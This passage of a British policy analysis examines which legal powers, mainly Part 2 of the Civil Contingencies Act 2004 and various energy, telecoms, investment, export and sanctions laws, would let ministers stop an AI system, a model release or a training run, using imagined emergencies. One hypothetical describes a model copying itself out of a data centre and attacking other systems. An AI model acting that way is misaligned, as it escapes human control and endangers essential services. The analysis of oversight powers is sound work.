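### The effect on investment

Ministers want companies to build more data centres in Britain, and investors are likely to ask about a power to close them. The exercises and equipment would probably cost little compared with an AI data centre. Investors would worry more about losing revenue in a long shutdown and about the broad meaning of "catastrophic risk". The High Court could order compensation, but only if the minister had used the enforcement powers. A clear right to compensation for companies that obeyed and had done nothing wrong would ease much of this concern, though taxpayers might have to pay for it.

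Customers already worry about losing access. ITPro reported that 74% of respondents to a survey by Proton, which sells privacy-focused online services, feared that someone might cut off their services. ITPro cited the survey as part of its evidence that businesses in Britain and Europe increasingly fear that the US government could shut off their cloud services. Some of these businesses might see a British switch as one more risk, while others might prefer a power with published limits to a foreign one they cannot influence. American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. If it passed, investors would have less reason to avoid Britain for having a similar power.

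### Models that run abroad

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the government's objection more bluntly. He told the BBC that switching off access to a model in an emergency would do little to protect people in Britain, who were "still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from his remark.

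He is right that no British order could stop a superintelligent system in California. The clause deals with a more limited danger, an AI system that is damaging essential services in Britain. If that system runs in a British data centre, the minister could have it stopped, wherever its developer is based. If it runs in Virginia, shutting British data centres would not stop it, though it might remove some of its targets at enormous cost. The power's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how many powerful models run in Britain, and on whether an attacker could quickly move a model elsewhere.

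The same limit applies to open-weight models. A shutdown might stop one copy while a hundred others kept running, but it could still be worth doing if that copy was attacking a power company.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed powers but said they solved only half the problem, because foreign governments and companies can already cut off services that Britain relies on. He wanted the public sector to buy British technology first, which would help his own business, but his concern is reasonable given the American restrictions on Fable 5 in June.

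An order to British organisations to stop using a model would be more useful against a foreign system. A minister could tell hospitals, banks and power companies to disconnect from it, and British courts could enforce the order against them even if they had no power over the developer. This would deal with a widely used model that had started to malfunction or that someone had tampered with, but it would not stop an attack by a system that had never had permission to connect. Neither version of the last-resort clause clearly provides for such an order, but the government's September amendments on national security directions do, for certain organisations that run or supply essential services.

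## What the Civil Contingencies Act would allow

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary law in an emergency without asking Parliament first, and that law could order a data centre to stop operating. Ministers have no purpose-built way to do this. Alex Sobel told MPs on 2 June 2026 that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangered people or infrastructure. James Frith, the Cabinet Office minister who replied, did not mention the Act. He spoke about Britain's access to AI capabilities, according to Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026).

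Part 1 of the Act requires the emergency services, utilities and other bodies to prepare for disasters. Part 2 contains the emergency powers. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that these powers descend from the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which made the defence regulations of the First World War permanent (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

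Whether ministers could use Part 2 against an AI system depends on the facts, so it helps to consider three imagined cases. In the first, AI agents have knocked out card payments and hospital records across several English regions. In the second, AISI finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks on its own. The developer still plans to release it, and nobody has yet come to harm. In the third, a company is training a very capable model in a British data centre.

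### Which AI harms count as an emergency

Section 19, in Part 2 of the Act, defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. Damage to welfare or the environment can be to the whole country, one of its four nations or an English region. Part 1 has a looser test that covers damage in any "place", so Part 2 seems to be meant for emergencies larger than one at a single hospital.

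Damage to human welfare counts only if the event involves, causes or may cause at least one of these:

- death, illness or injury;
- people losing their homes, or property being damaged;
- interruptions to supplies of essentials, namely food, water, fuel, energy and money;
- interruptions to health services, transport or communications.

Environmental damage means contamination with biological, chemical or radioactive matter, or harm to plant or animal life.

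Neither list includes AI, but an emergency caused by AI can still qualify because the lists describe harms, not their causes. The outage qualifies because it disrupts both the supply of money and health services. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would qualify too, although it would probably fall outside the last-resort powers that Sobel proposed. Ministers could declare an emergency without proving that AI was responsible, but they would need some evidence that it was before ordering a particular AI system to stop.

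Some serious AI harms fall outside the definition. An AI-run campaign of false information before an election does not disrupt anything on the list, unless it leads to violence or something similar. The theft of government secrets by another country's AI agents would probably not qualify either, short of war or terrorism. Section 19 lets a Secretary of State add the disruption of other services if both Houses approve a draft order. Ministers could add cloud computing this way without a new Act, which would settle whether a failure of data centres was itself an emergency. The change would not cover a model that had not disrupted anything.

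No minister appears to have said publicly that Part 2 would cover an AI emergency. The nearest statement came in October 2025, when an MP asked whether the Act was adequate for responding to cyber attacks. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that it was "deliberately broad ranging" and that the country had arrangements for such attacks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). His reply supports using the Act in the outage but doesn't address the other two cases.

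In February 2026, Jarvis was asked more directly about adding scenarios in which people lose control of AI to the National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers. He answered that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge, whereas Part 2 of the Act deals with sudden ones. The label has no legal effect on the Act, but it suggests that the government's published plans approach AI more as a gradual problem than as a possible emergency.

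The government's legal advice would show whether its lawyers have considered the matter, but it is confidential. In July 2026 an MP asked how often departments had consulted the Law Officers, the government's most senior lawyers, on the use of emergency powers. In reply, the government cited the convention that keeps such advice confidential (UK Parliament (2026)).

### When an emergency is "about to occur"

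Before making regulations, ministers must be satisfied that three conditions in section 21 are met. The most important for AI is that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* still had this wording in July 2026. Section 21 does not define "about to", and it sets no number of hours or days and no minimum probability.

The outage meets this condition because it is already happening. For the unreleased model, ministers would have to argue either that an emergency is "about to occur" or, more ambitiously, that one is already occurring. Section 19 covers a "situation which threatens" serious damage, so an emergency can exist before any damage does. Ministers could argue that a model able to shut down hospitals is such a situation from the day its developer finishes it.

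That argument probably goes too far. A laboratory that stores deadly viruses also has the means to cause serious damage, and if that were enough, Britain would be in a permanent state of emergency. A court would probably ask what was going to happen, how likely it was and how soon. Guidance from Ready Scotland, the Scottish Government's site on preparing for emergencies, describes pre-emptive use as an attempt to prevent or limit "an expected emergency". A minister can act before an expected attack starts, but needs more than a test result showing that an attack is possible.

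Whether ministers could use the Act could therefore depend on the developer's plans, even if the test results were the same. If the developer intends to release the model in a month and is still repairing its safeguards, an emergency is probably not about to occur. Ministers would have a strong case if the developer were going to publish the weights tonight and the intelligence agencies knew of a criminal group waiting to use them to attack hospitals, or if somebody had already stolen a copy and begun looking for targets.

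The difficult case lies between these, when the developer will publish the weights tonight but nobody knows of a planned attack. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so tonight is the last chance to prevent harm, yet the first attack might come next week or next year. Ministers would say that an emergency is "about to occur" if this is their last chance to prevent it. The developer would reply that the words refer to the emergency itself, and that publishing software is not an emergency. The developer's reading is closer to the text, but a court might still accept the ministers' if AISI could show that an unskilled person could use the model to cause deaths within days.

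An ordinary training run would not meet the condition, however large it was. A general warning about the pace of AI, such as the one AISI sent Andy Burnham in November, would not meet it either. Evidence about this particular run might be enough. For example, if engineers found that the model was copying itself out of the data centre or attacking other companies' systems, ministers could reasonably conclude that serious damage was close. However, the developer would probably find out first, and no general law requires it to tell the government.

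### Necessity and urgency

The other two conditions are that new provisions are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency, and that the need for them is urgent.

Under section 21, a new provision is necessary if relying on existing law would risk serious delay, if ministers cannot find out in time whether existing law would work, or if existing law "might be insufficiently effective". These tests are generous, since ministers do not have to show that existing law is useless. TheyWorkForYou's *Conditions for making emergency regulations* (2004) records that when the bill was in committee in February 2004, the Liberal Democrat MP Alistair Carmichael proposed deleting one of the three grounds to probe the reasons for it.

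The absence of a frontier AI law makes necessity easier to establish. In the case of the unreleased model, ministers could point out that no Act gives them a power designed to stop the release. The developer might object that ministers created this gap themselves, because they promised such an Act in 2024 and then decided against it. Nothing in section 21 prevents ministers from using Part 2 to fill a gap they created, although the history would be embarrassing in court.

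Urgency is harder to show when there is time to legislate. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, so a minister with a month's notice of a release could ask for an emergency law, though that would not be realistic with a day's notice. In the outage, restoring hospital services is obviously urgent, but a particular measure might not be. For example, a rule requiring every data centre to install new equipment by the spring could wait for an ordinary bill.

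### Who makes the regulations

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a form of law that he approves on ministers' advice at a meeting of the Privy Council. If arranging this would cause serious delay, section 20 allows a senior minister to make the regulations alone. The Prime Minister, any Secretary of State and the commissioners of the Treasury count as senior ministers. A delay is serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it. A minister could easily show such a risk while hospitals were losing their records.

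Either way, the regulations must begin with a statement in which the person making them describes the emergency and declares that the section 21 conditions are met and that the provisions are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. A minister acting alone must also declare that waiting for the King would have caused serious delay.

Section 20 does not require ministers to consult AISI or any other expert. A Secretary of State could lawfully declare that an AI system was about to cause a disaster without asking the people who had tested it, though that would be foolish and hard to defend later. The Act does require ministers to consult the devolved governments or the Welsh legislature when regulations affect their nations, but they can skip this if the matter is urgent, and a failure to consult does not invalidate the regulations.

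### What the regulations may do

Section 22 allows emergency regulations to contain anything that an Act of Parliament could, provided it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. For example, regulations may ban specified activities, require people to carry out duties, change or suspend other laws, and allow ministers to give orders, including spoken ones. They may also provide for taking or destroying property, with or without compensation, and allow the Defence Council to authorise the use of the armed forces.

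In the outage, ministers could order a data centre to disconnect an AI system, require its developer's British staff to help investigators, tell hospitals to stop using the affected software, and commandeer computers to restore patient records. They could also use the regulations to tell banks how to keep payments going, because section 22 lists protecting the activities of banks among the purposes regulations can serve.

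The power to requisition property clearly covers the machines in a data centre, but it may not cover a model's weights, because English courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat information as property. Ministers could avoid the problem by ordering the company to hand over a copy of the weights or delete its own, since the regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could.

These powers are wider than those in Sobel's clause. Ministers could use them on a model that had escaped from a laboratory before release, and to protect a company from being sued by its customers for obeying orders.

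The definition of an emergency covers events outside the United Kingdom, so an attack by a model running in Virginia can trigger the powers if it threatens serious damage in Britain. But a company in Virginia might not obey the regulations.

### What they may not do

Under section 23, each provision must be appropriate for dealing with the emergency and in "due proportion" to the part it addresses. The regulations must name the nations or regions where they apply. They may not impose military service, ban strikes or other industrial action, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act.

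The limits on punishment would matter most to a technology company. Regulations may make it an offence to break them, disobey an order made under them or obstruct someone enforcing them. Only magistrates, or a sheriff in Scotland, may try these offences, and the maximum penalties are three months in prison and a fine at level 5 on the standard scale. That level is £5,000 in Scotland but has had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015, so a court there could impose a fine large enough to matter to a large company. The maximum prison term is far shorter than the two years in the Lords version of the last-resort clause.

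Ministers might try to get round these limits with a civil penalty, such as a share of a company's turnover. Section 23 restricts only offences, so its wording allows this, but a judge might see it as an evasion. In an emergency, it would be more useful to give officials the power to enter the building and switch off the machines.

### An order to stop a data centre

Suppose investigators trace the outage to an AI system in a data centre in Slough. In plain words, the regulations might read:

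1. AI-driven attacks are disrupting payments and hospitals. The Secretary of State is satisfied that these rules are necessary, urgent, appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights, and that waiting for an Order in Council would cause serious delay.
2. These rules apply throughout the United Kingdom.
3. The operator of the named data centre must stop the named AI system within one hour of receiving this order. If it cannot isolate the system, it must switch off the computers that are running it.
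4. The operator must keep services to hospitals running wherever this is safe.
5. Nobody may restart, copy or move the AI system without the Secretary of State's permission. The operator must preserve its records and any stored copies.
6. If the operator does not comply, officials may enter the data centre and stop the system themselves. The Secretary of State may give the operator further orders for this purpose, in writing or by telephone.
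7. Customers may not sue the operator for losses that result from obeying these rules.
8. Disobeying them is an offence. The maximum penalty is three months in prison and a level 5 fine.
9. A senior minister must appoint an emergency coordinator for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and one for each English region.
10. These rules end after 14 days.

The regulations would also need to define an AI system. *Alex Sobel's amendment* defines one as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate predictions, digital content or recommendations, and a drafter could adapt this definition.

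Most of this draft falls well within section 22. The third rule is the most open to challenge, because switching off a whole hall of computers could do more harm than the attack. The order is easier to defend as proportionate because it requires the operator to try isolation first, protects hospitals and has an early end date. If the operator had already isolated the system, the power to switch off everything else would be very hard to justify.

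Regulations limited to the South East would interfere with fewer people than nationwide ones, but someone could move the AI system to a data centre in London, which counts as a separate region. Nationwide regulations would cover such a move, but Section 24 requires regulations to provide for a coordinator in Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and every English region affected. England has nine regions, so using nationwide regulations to shut down one data centre in Slough would require 12 appointments. The government closed its regional offices in 2010, and an official review has since recommended abolishing the role of regional coordinator. The appointments need not delay the shutdown, because the regulations only have to require them.

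Ministers could not use the same draft against the unreleased model, because the draft's first rule would be false. They would have to name an emergency that was about to occur and explain why they expected it. If they could do that, the rest of the draft would need little change. A 14-day ban on publishing the weights would be far less drastic than destroying them.

An order affecting the training run would be the easiest to carry out and the hardest to justify. The machines are in Britain, the operator can cut the power, and developers normally save copies of a model during training, so a pause need not waste the work already done. If there were good evidence that the model was attacking systems outside the data centre, a short pause would probably be proportionate. An order to delete every copy would need a much better reason, such as a real risk that someone would steal the model from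 storage.

### Thirty days, seven days and five days

Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, counting the day ministers make them, or on any earlier date set in the regulations. A senior minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days, counting the day they are laid, unless both the Commons and the Lords approve them within that time.

If a minister made the regulations on Monday 7 December 2026 and laid them before Parliament the next day, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of 14 December. With that approval, they could last until the end of 5 January 2027.

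Parliament must decide on the regulations even if ministers make them during a recess. If either House is not due to sit within five days, counting the day ministers made the regulations, its Speaker must recall it within that time. If ministers made regulations on 23 December, for example, MPs and peers would have to return by 27 December. If Parliament is between sessions, the King must summon it within the same period.

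Parliament also has more control over these regulations than over ordinary secondary legislation. Both Houses together can change emergency regulations or end them early, and either House can end them on its own by withholding approval during the first seven days. A government with a large majority in the Commons would therefore still need the Lords' approval, and it has no such majority there.

Parliament's vote would come too late to affect some decisions. A data centre could be switched off for a week before MPs and peers voted, and ending the regulations would not undo what anyone had done under them. If an operator had deleted a model's weights on the minister's orders, Parliament could not restore them by rejecting the regulations. A good regulation would require the operator to keep a secure copy until Parliament had voted.

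The time limits suit the outage, which engineers might repair within a month, much better than the unreleased model, which will be just as capable when the regulations expire. Ministers may then make new regulations, and the Act sets no limit on how often. But each time they would have to show that an emergency existed or was about to occur and that the need was urgent, and both Houses would have to approve again. That would be difficult after a month without incident. The sensible course would be to use Part 2 to hold the model back for a few weeks while Parliament passed a specific law.

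### Review by the courts

Emergency regulations can do anything an Act can, but they are easier to challenge in court. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights because section 30 requires courts to treat them as subordinate legislation, even when they amend an Act. If an Act breaches the Human Rights Act, judges can declare that it does, but the Act remains in force until Parliament changes it.

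A data centre operator would probably rely on the right to peaceful enjoyment of its possessions, which companies have as well as people. The state can interfere with this right in the public interest if it strikes a fair balance. Taking property without paying for it usually fails that test, so ministers would be taking a legal risk if they used the power in section 22 to confiscate property without compensation. A news organisation whose website went down in the same shutdown could rely on freedom of expression.

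The operator could also argue that the regulations went beyond the powers in the Act. Part 2 requires the minister to be "satisfied" that the conditions are met, which leaves more to the minister's judgement than the "reasonable grounds" in Sobel's clause. Judges would still ask whether a reasonable minister could have been satisfied on the evidence. In the outage, the answer would almost certainly be yes. With the unreleased model, the developer could call its own experts to say AISI's tests exaggerated the danger, and the case could depend on the meaning of "about to occur".

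The pandemic suggests that judges would give ministers considerable discretion. In 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected businessman Simon Dolan's challenge to England's first lockdown, and was reluctant to second-guess political decisions about an uncertain and fast-moving danger. A court might scrutinise an order against one company, based on one set of tests, more closely than rules for a whole population, because it could examine the facts in detail.

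Ministers could not easily prevent such a case, because they must have regard to the importance of letting Parliament, the High Court and Scotland's Court of Session hold proceedings about the regulations. A judge can hear an urgent application within hours, which might spare a company a long shutdown, but not the first few hours.

### Why ministers have never used Part 2

No government has ever made emergency regulations under Part 2, as the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirms. Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the Lords committee in July 2026 that she hoped this would remain so.

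The Covid-19 pandemic was the most obvious occasion to use the Act's emergency powers. It threatened life, health services and the supply of goods, so it plainly met the definition of an emergency. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) states that the government "carefully considered" using the powers but did not need them. Ministers used public health law for the lockdown and a new law, the Coronavirus Act, for much of the rest.

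Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, gave a more legal reason in March 2020. He told MPs that legal experts considered the government to have known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the Act. That reading is stricter than the Act's text, which does not exclude foreseen emergencies. But it could cause trouble in an AI case, because AISI has been warning about the cyber abilities of frontier models for months, and a developer could argue that ministers had plenty of time to ask Parliament for a law. Ministers would have to answer that they had known about the general risk but not about the specific attack or release.

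There is also a political explanation for the government's decision not to use the Act for Covid, though people in Whitehall still dispute the reason, according to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (2026), a paper for the University of Exeter. Mason cites the legal scholar Clive Walker, who argued in 2014 that politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to accept the scrutiny that comes with the powers. Mason somewhat overstates that scrutiny by describing it as parliamentary renewal every seven days. Parliament must approve the regulations once, within seven days of their being laid. They lapse after at most 30 days, and the government must then make new ones to keep the powers.

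Walker's explanation fits the pandemic fairly well. The Commons did not vote on the first lockdown regulations until May 2020, whereas Part 2 would have required both Houses to approve them within about a week. A minister facing an AI emergency might likewise prefer a narrower law with an easier procedure, if one existed.

### What the reviews concluded

Official reviews have defended the Act. One in 2017 found it fit for purpose. The 2022 review recommended only one change to the emergency powers, removing the regional coordinators, and described the conditions on their use, which officials call the "triple lock", as robust and necessary. In the review's consultation, 77% of those who answered the question about the triple lock opposed changing it. The review also said the government should keep relying on laws written for particular dangers wherever possible, because Parliament has already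 examined them and the people who must obey them know what they contain.

That is a sound policy for floods or fuel shortages, for which such laws exist, but it works less well for frontier AI, for which the government has so far declined to write one. The Cabinet Office also warns planners not to assume that emergency powers will be available, so it would be inconsistent to argue that Part 2 makes an AI law unnecessary.

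Others have wanted broader reform. *Whole-of-society resilience* (Crick, 2026) reports that the National Preparedness Commission, an independent body, published its own review in 2022, which argued for involving the whole of society in preparing for emergencies. The paper lists AI-enabled systems among the things that now link failures in one sector to failures in another. In 2025 the public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended that the government review Part 2 and consider using it as a temporary framework at the start of a serious emergency, until Parliament has passed a more specific law. The same approach would suit an AI incident that required action before Parliament could pass a bill but lasted longer than a single set of regulations could cover.

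Mason writes that defence specialists widely regard the powers as inadequate for a war against a country of similar strength. By the end of the Second World War, ministers had made 377 defence regulations under an Act that Parliament passed in August 1939. Part 2 would be a poor replacement for that Act, since it rules out compulsory military service and its regulations expire within a month. The government plans a Defence Readiness Bill, and Hargreaves told the Lords committee that in a war the government would probably ask Parliament for separate powers.

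An AI emergency that lasted only days would not run into those limits, but it could run into another problem described in Mason's paper. Before 1939, officials kept a War Book with detailed instructions for each department, and they assumed that people who had never worked with it could put it into effect. Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant at the time, recorded that this proved wrong. Ministers who had never rehearsed an AI shutdown could have the same trouble using Part 2, however wide its powers are.

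The government is now reviewing the Act again. It asked for views between July and early October 2026, including on whether the triple lock is still appropriate, and has promised to respond within 12 weeks, by the end of December. It expects to publish the review in 2027. Hargreaves also told the Lords committee that officials were studying a possible gap. He said the existing powers were "very general" for dealing with a business whose decisions are rational for itself but might lead to an emergency for everyone else. He compared this to pollution, which the law already restrains. He did not mention AI in that answer, but a developer about to release a dangerous model closely fits his description.

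## Other powers ministers already hold

Before ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, they have to consider whether existing law would be enough. Parliament has given them many narrower powers to deal with matters such as power cuts, company takeovers, telephone networks, illegal content, arms exports and foreign criminals, but it wrote none of these powers for frontier AI.

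The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The government has no powers designed for AI emergencies, but some older powers might be broader than that conclusion suggests. Whether they apply depends on whether ministers want to stop an AI system that is attacking hospitals from a British data centre, the imminent release of a dangerous model, or a training run.

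### Cutting off the electricity

The most direct way to stop a data centre is to cut its power. The *Energy Act 1976* lets a Secretary of State restrict or ban the use of electricity, and an order can apply to a single site. The Act also covers petroleum products, so ministers could stop the operator from switching to diesel generators. In normal times, however, they may restrict the use of energy only to conserve it, and must first consult organisations representing the people affected.

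The full powers require an Order in Council declaring an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. A minister can then direct any business on how it uses electricity, and can ban its use for "specified purposes". Read literally, these powers would let a minister stop a company from training a model while allowing it to keep hospital records running in the same building. Anyone who disobeyed could go to prison for two years, as could directors who had agreed to the breach or caused it by neglect. The Order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. With their approval, it can last a year, and they can renew it.

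Courts expect ministers to use a power for the purpose Parliament gave it, so a minister who claimed to be saving energy in order to stop a dangerous training run would probably lose a legal challenge. Ministers would have a much stronger case for using the Act if AI agents had attacked the electricity grid and caused a shortage, but switching off a particular data centre would still have to help with the shortage.

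The government obtained an Order under the 1976 Act during a real energy shortage in September 2000, when protesters blockading oil depots had left much of the country short of petrol. The temporary law that the Act replaced, the *Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973*, also dates from a real energy shortage. It became law on 6 December 1973, less than four weeks before the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week.

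The *Electricity Act 1989* gives ministers a simpler power over the companies that generate, carry and supply electricity. After consulting a company, a minister can order it to do a particular thing to reduce the effects of an emergency, but again only if the emergency may disrupt electricity supplies. A data centre is only a customer, so the Act does not bind it, but in such an emergency the minister could order a network company to disconnect it.

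The official plan for using both Acts, the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), is designed to ration electricity during a shortage. It divides most customers into 18 blocks, which lose power in turn for about three hours at a time. Network companies must be ready to start within 24 hours of the minister's decision. Data centres that are vital to essential services can apply for protection, though generally only if standby generators could not keep those services going. A protected data centre must still cut its consumption, as far as reasonably practicable, to what the essential service needs. A company training a model there might therefore have to pause during a shortage, for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

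### Cutting off the network

The Communications Act 2003, which Parliament strengthened in 2021, lets ministers designate a supplier as a security risk and order telecoms companies to limit or stop their use of its products. In October 2022 the government used this power against the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, ordering 35 telecoms operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

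If ministers designated an AI developer in the same way, they could stop BT from using the developer's model to run a network, but they could not stop a hospital or a bank from using it. The seven-year timetable for Huawei, which began with a government decision in 2020, reflects the difficulty of replacing masts and cables, and a company could stop using software much sooner.

An older provision of the Act, section 132, would be more useful in an emergency. If a Secretary of State reasonably believes it is necessary for national security, or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, they can require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service. The company can object afterwards.

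Ministers could try to use section 132 to make telecoms companies disconnect a data centre from which an AI system was attacking hospitals. This may be the fastest existing way to contain such a system, perhaps within hours. But the model would keep running inside the building, and any hospital records stored there would also go offline. The disconnection would not affect copies of the model elsewhere. There is no well-known case of a minister using the power, so nobody can be sure how quickly Ofcom and the companies would act.

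### Blocking a chatbot

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to protect people from illegal content and children from harmful content. It mainly covers search engines and services where users can see each other's posts. A chatbot that searches the web or lets people share its output can fall within the Act, but one that only replies to its user may not. Ministers said in February 2026 that they would close this gap for illegal content.

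Ofcom enforces the Act, and ministers cannot order it to block a service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms to withdraw their services or internet providers to block access in Britain. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot.

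Blocking a website would protect British users from what a chatbot shows them, but not a British hospital from an attacker using the same model abroad. An AI agent that breaks into a network is not publishing content. The Act also does not cover how a developer trains a model or uses it internally.

### Exports and sanctions

Export controls cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. A company needs a licence to send anything on the government's control lists out of the country, including by email or download. The maximum sentence for evading the controls is ten years in prison. Model weights have no entry of their own on the British lists, though ministers could add one through secondary legislation. Ministers can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that someone may intend to use it in weapons of mass destruction.

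The American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how effective export powers can be when the developer is based in the country that imposes them. Britain has fewer opportunities to use such powers. An export control on model weights would matter if Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, wanted to send weights from Britain to its parent company in California. It would not affect a model that an American company trained and stored in the United States. It also would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model within Britain, since nothing would leave the country.

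Under the cyber sanctions rules, the Foreign Secretary can freeze the assets of any person or organisation reasonably suspected of involvement in serious cyber attacks. People in Britain are then banned from paying the target or supplying it with resources. The freeze takes effect immediately and without warning. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States and Australia in sanctioning Zservers, a Russian company that rented computers to ransomware gangs.

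Ministers could likewise sanction a company that knowingly hosts criminal AI agents. Sanctions would make it harder for the company to get paid, but would not shut down its computers in Russia. They would be poorly suited to dealing with a careless developer, because selling a model that criminals misuse is not the same as taking part in their attacks. Ministers cannot sanction an AI system itself, because it is not a legal person.

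### The powers compared

The two remaining powers are in the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which lets ministers intervene in deals, and the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which mainly covers surveillance. The table's speed estimates are rough where the law sets no time limit.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides, and whom it binds | What they can order | Speed | Maximum penalty | Use against a frontier model |
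|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Act 1976 | Need to save energy, or an emergency affecting fuel or electricity | Secretary of State, after an Order in Council for the full powers; any business using energy in the UK | Limits or bans on using electricity, even at one site | Hours or days with an Order; longer without | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine | Could stop training or use in Britain, but only to deal with an energy problem |
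| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 | Emergency that may disrupt electricity supplies | Secretary of State; electricity companies | Disconnection of customers | After consultation; rota cuts within 24 hours | None in the section itself | Same limit on purpose; does not bind data centres |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Suspected security risk from someone gaining control of a company or asset | Secretary of State; people and companies with a link to the UK | Block, reverse or attach conditions to the deal | Interim order at once; final decision normally within 75 working days | Five years in prison; fine of £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher | Could stop a transfer, and perhaps a release |
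| National security notice, Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Necessary for national security | Secretary of State and a senior judge; telecoms operators in the UK | Any specified steps that are proportionate | Probably days or weeks | Court injunction, with punishment for contempt | Could stop or isolate a model in Britain if the company counts as an operator |
| Communications Act 2003, supplier directions | Necessary for national security | Secretary of State; public telecoms companies | Stop using a supplier's products | Usually months, after consultation | 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day | Could remove a model from telecoms networks only |
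| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Secretary of State, through Ofcom; network and service providers | Suspend or restrict a network or service | Possibly hours | Unlimited fine | Could disconnect a data centre; the model would keep running |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Failure to deal with illegal content or protect children | Ofcom, and a court for blocking; online services with UK users | Changes to the service; blocking in Britain | Usually months; interim court orders are faster | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Could limit public access to some chatbots |
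| Export controls | Item is on a control list, or has a suspected weapons use | Business secretary; exporters | Refuse a licence | At once for a suspected weapons use; weeks to change a list | Ten years in prison | Could keep weights in Britain if they are already here |
| Cyber sanctions | Reasonable suspicion of involvement in serious cyber attacks | Foreign Secretary; everyone in the UK, and British people and companies abroad | Freeze assets and bar payments | At once | Seven years in prison | Could cut off a criminal user or host, but hardly a developer |

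The investment Act and national security notices are the strongest candidates because they could apply to the model itself. Section 132 may be faster, but it covers only connections.

### Treating a release as a deal

If ministers reasonably suspect a risk to national security, the National Security and Investment Act lets them examine a deal in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. The Act applies whatever the buyer's nationality (Scott, *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021*, 2026). In practice, the minister for the Cabinet Office makes the decisions. Louise Haigh took over that job in July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

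The Act defines "asset" broadly to include commercially valuable information, such as source code, algorithms and software. This definition almost certainly covers model weights. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that allows them to use it, even if the original owner keeps it.

Ministers relied on that wide meaning in July 2022. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese firm, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which planned to develop and sell products with it. Although no company was changing hands, the minister treated the licence as a trigger event, the Act's term for a deal ministers can examine, and blocked it because the technology had possible military uses, according to the UK Government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022).

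Developers usually publish open-weight models under a licence too. Each business that accepts the licence acquires a right to use the model, which looks similar to the Manchester case. If the Act treats the two alike, ministers could call in a release before it happened, because the Act covers planned deals as well as completed ones. They could then forbid publication by interim order while they assessed the risk. Under Part 2 of the Act, the assessment can take 30 working days and then another 45, not counting time spent waiting for information that ministers have demanded.

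This would give ministers several months to consider the dangerous model, without having to show that an emergency was "about to occur". But this reading of the Act is novel, and a developer would have good arguments against it. Ministers must also send the call-in notice to the acquirer, and nobody knows in advance who will download a public model. They could try naming a cloud company that planned to offer the model to customers, but the developer might drop that company and publish anyway.

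The weights must also be in use in connection with activities in Britain or supplies to people there. An American developer could argue that its unreleased model was not yet in use for either. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a list last updated in April 2026, includes share purchases, joint ventures and asset deals, but no public software release.

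The Act might even cover some training runs. A developer that rents computers in a British data centre acquires a right to use them, and the computers count as assets. Ministers could argue that the rental was a trigger event and attach conditions to it, such as a supervisor inside the building. They would have to show that the security risk came from the rental and act within six months of learning about the deal. That deadline may rule out a large data centre contract that ministers have known about for longer.

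The Act would not apply to a developer that trains a model on its own computers and uses it internally, however dangerous the model is, because the developer acquires nothing from anyone else.

Ministers use the Act sparingly. They received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and made nine final orders, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025/26 Annual Report Published*. They blocked only one deal, a joint venture that might have passed graphene technology to a Chinese company. Most of the 45 orders since the regime began have required a business to change how it protects its technology or data. That experience would help ministers set conditions on an AI company, but most of the work has involved weeks of assessment and discussion with the parties.

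### A secret order to a data centre

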